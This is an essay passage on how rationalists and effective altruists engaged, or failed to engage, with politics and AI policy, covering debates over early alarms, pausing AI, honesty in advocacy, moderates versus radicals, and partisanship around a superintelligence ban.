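Effective altruists have argued about this at length, partly because some of them think the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" did the most damage in their own movement. One critic suggested that it may have aged worse than any other rationalist idea. When somebody objected that Yudkowsky's essay seemed measured, the critic admitted to relying on social experience and intuition. The critic also blamed the Bay Area's libertarian distrust of government, the expectation of a fast takeoff and the habit of treating AI risk as a purely technical problem.

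In 2025 another effective altruist argued that silence about politics sustains itself. Newcomers see that nobody prominent discusses the subject and conclude that it can't matter much. Organisations that do analyse politics keep the results private, so nobody else can build on them. The writer's main example was the cuts to American foreign aid in early 2025, which surprised most effective altruists although they had worked on global health for years. In September 2024, after an hour or two of research, the writer had estimated that electing Kamala Harris would mean about $16 billion more in aid over four years. When readers asked how anyone could have used such a forecast, the writer suggested helping to defeat Trump or making contingency plans, but wasn't sure how much the plans would have helped.

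The clearest effect of the late entry on AI policy was a delay in concrete proposals. Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide halt in March 2023, and MIRI's team published its detailed treaty 32 months later, in November 2025. In between, Bourgon told senators what an agreement should achieve but could not give them a limit on training computation. People who had spent the 2010s in Washington might also have avoided the hasty hiring that reportedly hurt the Center for AI Policy.

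ControlAI's record suggests that a late start needn't do so much harm. The group began with no contacts in the British parliament and had more than 100 signatures about 15 months after its briefings started. If a new group with a willing audience can catch up in a year or two, rationalists lost a year or two of results by entering late, rather than a decade's worth. That loss could still matter a great deal if the Senate forums of 2023 were a rare opportunity.

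### Would anyone have listened?

Elon Musk had far better access to politicians than any rationalist, but his early attempt to get AI regulated achieved little. In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked them to regulate it before it was too late. President Obama's advisers had already considered the danger and decided it wasn't an immediate threat. A few dozen LessWrong users with junior jobs in Congress would probably have done no better at persuading officials that AI might kill everyone.

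Rationalists might have done better at less dramatic work, such as studying treaties and learning how committees operate. One effective altruist who had expected governments to take AI risk seriously without prompting argued that officials usually regulate a frightening new technology, though not always thoughtfully. If that is right, rationalists needed to know by 2023 which rules would help, how inspectors could check compliance and whom to call, but didn't need to raise the alarm in 2013. Treaty research would have cost little money, and people could have done this work without believing that extinction was imminent.

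### Would an early alarm have sped up the race?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argued that warnings about superintelligence mostly persuade people to build it. Landau-Taylor, who took part in LessWrong from 2012 to about 2016, recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, why their awareness campaign wouldn't simply inspire more AI research. By his account, both already knew the argument, agreed that the campaign might well make things worse, and gave no reason to think its benefits would outweigh that risk. This is one person's memory of a private conversation, but most of the history he gives is public.

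Peter Thiel met a founder of DeepMind at an event run by MIRI's predecessor and became the company's first investor. In 2015 Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety, and within months they helped found OpenAI. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences. Landau-Taylor says he and others were wrong about one thing in 2013. They imagined a contest between countries, like the Space Race, but the race that followed was between American companies looking for profit.

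He expects governments to react as the founders did. He argues that once the United States believes AI will decide the future, it will pay for military AI research, as it has with other powerful technologies over the past century. Grace's examples of technologies that people have held back are evidence against such a broad rule, although none of those technologies offered a way to win a war.

The evidence since Landau-Taylor's essay is mixed. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which is close to what Landau-Taylor predicted. But the American government hasn't taken AI research away from the companies, and Trump's reasons seem to be economic growth and competition with China, which he would have cared about even if MIRI had never existed. An alarm in 2013 might have had a worse effect, because there was no industry to regulate and a new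 state project would have had almost no competitors. Or officials might have laughed at it, as the reporters did ten years later.

### Can buying time help?

Landau-Taylor also thinks slowing AI down would be useless even if governments agreed to it. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it well, and he sees American institutions getting worse. He thinks Eisenhower's administration would have handled a new technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's, so a ten-year delay could leave the decision to less competent people. He doesn't think the campaigners would decide more wisely either. He says rationalists had given up on training exceptional thinkers by about 2017, and effective altruists stopped believing their morals were superior when police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried.

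Landau-Taylor exempts Yudkowsky's plan from this criticism because Yudkowsky says what people would do with the time, which is create humans intelligent enough to solve alignment. Landau-Taylor allows 25 years to invent the technology and another 25 for the children to grow up, and considers even that wildly optimistic. He accepts the logic of the plan but thinks no government could enforce a worldwide ban for that long. He would rather people improved universities, companies and government in general.

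Several LessWrong readers answered that most people who want to buy time want it for alignment research, and that research accumulates even while institutions decay. This is a good answer, but it depends on the research going well. One of these readers had become pessimistic about solving alignment even with a hundred years of work, and guessed at a 25 per cent chance of success if they could build the field and set much of its culture themselves.

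Another reader thought that government interest would help safety more than it helped the race. By this reader's figures, the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. A government could increase safety spending a hundredfold for $10 billion, while the same increase in capabilities spending would cost $20 trillion, about two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. The arithmetic is right, although safety wouldn't improve in proportion to the money spent. Some of the same readers complained that most people who had joined the field worked on easier problems than alignment.

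An organiser at PauseAI, a campaign group, argued that much of the benefit of a pause comes from preparing for it. The organiser said that before countries can sign a treaty, they need ways to inspect each other, politicians who believe in the danger and voters who understand it. All of these would help even if the treaty failed. Another reader pointed out that many of the policy groups Landau-Taylor names don't seek a slowdown. They want companies to disclose more, or governments to fund safety research, so his argument about delay hardly applies to them.

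His essay has also dated in one respect. He wrote in January 2025 that there was no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. Campaigners most need to answer his warning about a military race, which doesn't depend on that claim.

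### Is it dishonest to ask for less than you want?

In late 2023, Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of misrepresenting its views for political reasons. They had met many people who privately thought AI progress should stop but publicly backed something milder, because they considered a stop politically impossible and wanted to keep their credibility. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

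They complained most about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. Safety researchers loudly praised these policies without saying that they wanted a halt. As a result, Leahy and Gabe often heard that theirs was a minority view even among people who worried about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Each person who stayed quiet to seem reasonable therefore made it harder for others to call for a halt.

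Commenters objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. Jason Green-Lowe met this standard at the Center for AI Policy. He lobbied for audits and said openly that an enforceable worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better.

Another commenter asked whether most people at the AI companies and Open Philanthropy even wanted a halt. If they didn't, treating silence as concealment would mean accusing people who honestly disagreed. Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence", but he published his views on the EA Forum the same day. He thought a united world could reduce the risk further with a long, enforced pause, but he supported scaling policies in the world as it was. His case suggests that some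 of the people they suspected of hiding a simple belief had more complicated views.

The accusation is more convincing against company leaders. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. The psychologist Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, told the senators that Altman hadn't revealed his worst fear. When pressed again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", which could mean extinction or a much smaller disaster.

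Campaigners who value candour still choose what to say first. ControlAI, which a commenter placed in the same camp as Leahy, talked to lawmakers first about extinction and later about prohibition. That seems honest to me only because ControlAI didn't hide its aim, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a campaigner is pacing an argument or concealing it.

### Who reasons better, moderates or radicals?

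Yudkowsky's 2007 warning was about losing the ability to judge a belief, which is a different problem from hiding it from others. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, thinks some campaigners are now losing that ability. His 2025 LessWrong post, *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, compares "radicals", who want burdensome restrictions on AI, with "moderates" like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to adopt safety measures that would burden them little.

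A moderate's audience knows the subject well, so it notices bluffs and weak arguments. A radical has to win the attention of politicians and voters who know little about AI and won't study it for long, which rewards slogans and confidence over accuracy. Shlegeris says people who work on radical change often seem sloppy to him and "engage as soldiers for their side". He finds it odd that LessWrong's users, who know the dangers of activism well, thought so little about them when they became activists. His evidence is his impression of people he has met, and he stresses that better reasoning habits wouldn't make the moderates' strategy right.

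Yudkowsky replied that moderates had a bad record. He cited two reports by Open Philanthropy's researchers, a forecast with a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI and another report that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. He thought such people were drawn to conclusions that sounded reasonable to their friends. Other readers found that he had given the wrong year for the forecast and misdescribed a step in the second report. That step estimated the incentives to build a particular kind of AI, not the chance that anyone would try.

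One reader also compared Open Philanthropy's forecast with Yudkowsky's own. In 2021 Yudkowsky had written that his median fell well before 2050. If he meant 2040, his estimate for that date was 50 per cent, while Open Philanthropy's forecast was about 25 per cent. The difference is real but much smaller than his scorn implied. Yudkowsky accepted the factual corrections. He had warned that people exaggerate for their side and then did it himself, but in a forum where even a reader who thought the second report was wrong in important ways would correct him.

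Several people doubted the comparison. One likened it to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Moderates ask which cheap measures a company might accept, a much easier question than how to change the way the whole world governs AI. Another commenter pointed out that company staff check a moderate's claims against the company's own assumptions, so the moderate may learn to share its blind spots. Friendship adds to this, because people find it hard to believe that their friends are doing something terrible. Shlegeris agrees that moderates can become too friendly and can't always say in public what they think of the companies.

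The main organiser of PauseAI's British branch replied that they had thought a lot about the risks of activism. Another PauseAI volunteer, who had left a job in machine learning, didn't recognise the description. This volunteer's group had recently campaigned over specific testing promises that it said Google DeepMind had broken, and had considered how the company's staff would feel. A third commenter agreed with Shlegeris but added that critics had spent a decade telling rationalists they cared too much about pure reasoning to get anything done. "The right amount of politics is not zero," this person wrote, and argued that the case about AI is strong enough to win by telling the whole truth.

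### What alliances do to beliefs

Campaigners who can't win alone need allies, who often want the same thing for other reasons. The arguments that won the most support for slowing AI were about lost jobs, copyright, false information and damage to romantic relationships. A reviewer of Grace's essay thought that anyone who accepted those as sufficient reasons would also have to oppose a large share of past inventions. The reviewer still thought alliances were probably worthwhile, but found it hard to stay in one without adopting the allies' beliefs.

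Malo Bourgon's remark to the Senate about his wife's design business is a mild example, since it has nothing to do with extinction but is easy for a politician to understand. He kept this popular complaint separate from his own. The temptation to use popular complaints has grown since then, because data centres now anger many more voters than superintelligence does. A campaigner who hears an ally exaggerate a data centre's water use faces the choice Yudkowsky described in 2007, between correcting a friend and keeping quiet.

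### Has the ban become a party issue?

In Congress, the warning about politics has mostly proved right so far, because superintelligence has become a partisan issue. Bernie Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, and the House members who have joined him or gone further, Greg Casar, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Yassamin Ansari, are all Democrats. Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, so a Republican who wants to ban it now has to contradict the leader of their party and agree with Sanders.

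The wider worry about AI is bipartisan. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, both signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Republican Josh Hawley sponsored the bill to evaluate the largest models, and the ten House members who wanted faster action on oversight came from both parties. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 about AI's growing role in daily life, about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited. But people can be concerned about AI without wanting to ban any of it, and Pew asked them before Sanders had a bill or Trump had attacked the idea.

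ControlAI reports that a lawmaker's party has made little difference in Britain. No British party leader has made the issue a test of loyalty. That may explain the contrast better than anything campaigners did.

As far as the public record shows, rationalists didn't choose Sanders as a sponsor, so they can't take much blame for the split. But the two candidates Eric Neyman recommended to LessWrong readers, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, were both Democrats. The effective altruist who complained about silence in 2025 proposed having openly partisan advocates in both parties instead of pretending to have no politics. Successful lobbies often work this way, but the writer admitted it would be difficult for a movement with few Republicans.

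### Which claims could anyone test?

Nobody can know how the 2010s would have gone with rationalists in Washington, so the largest claims on both sides will stay matters of judgement. Researchers could test several of the smaller claims.

| Claim | Testable? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier campaigning would have produced stricter AI laws | No | It depends on what officials would have done |
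| An alarm in 2013 would have started a race between states | No | It depends on what governments would have done |
| Political experience makes AI lobbyists more effective | Yes | Compare results per meeting for groups with more and less experienced staff |
| Warnings make officials keener to build AI | Partly | Ask officials about regulation and military spending before and after a briefing |
| Moderates secretly want a halt | Partly | Compare anonymous answers with the same group's public statements |
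| Campaigning harms judgement | Yes | Track the same people's forecasts and factual errors before and after they start |
| Trump's opposition turns Republicans against a ban | Yes | Tell a random half of respondents his view, then ask everyone about a ban |

The test of campaigners' judgement would have to follow the same people over time. If PauseAI's volunteers made more mistakes than Redwood's researchers, that difference might have existed before any of them took up politics. The poll would be cheap and quick. In earlier experiments, people moved towards their leader's view but still responded to arguments, so telling Republicans what Trump thinks would probably reduce their support for a ban without removing it. Also giving some respondents an argument for the ban could show how much of the lost support campaigners might win back.
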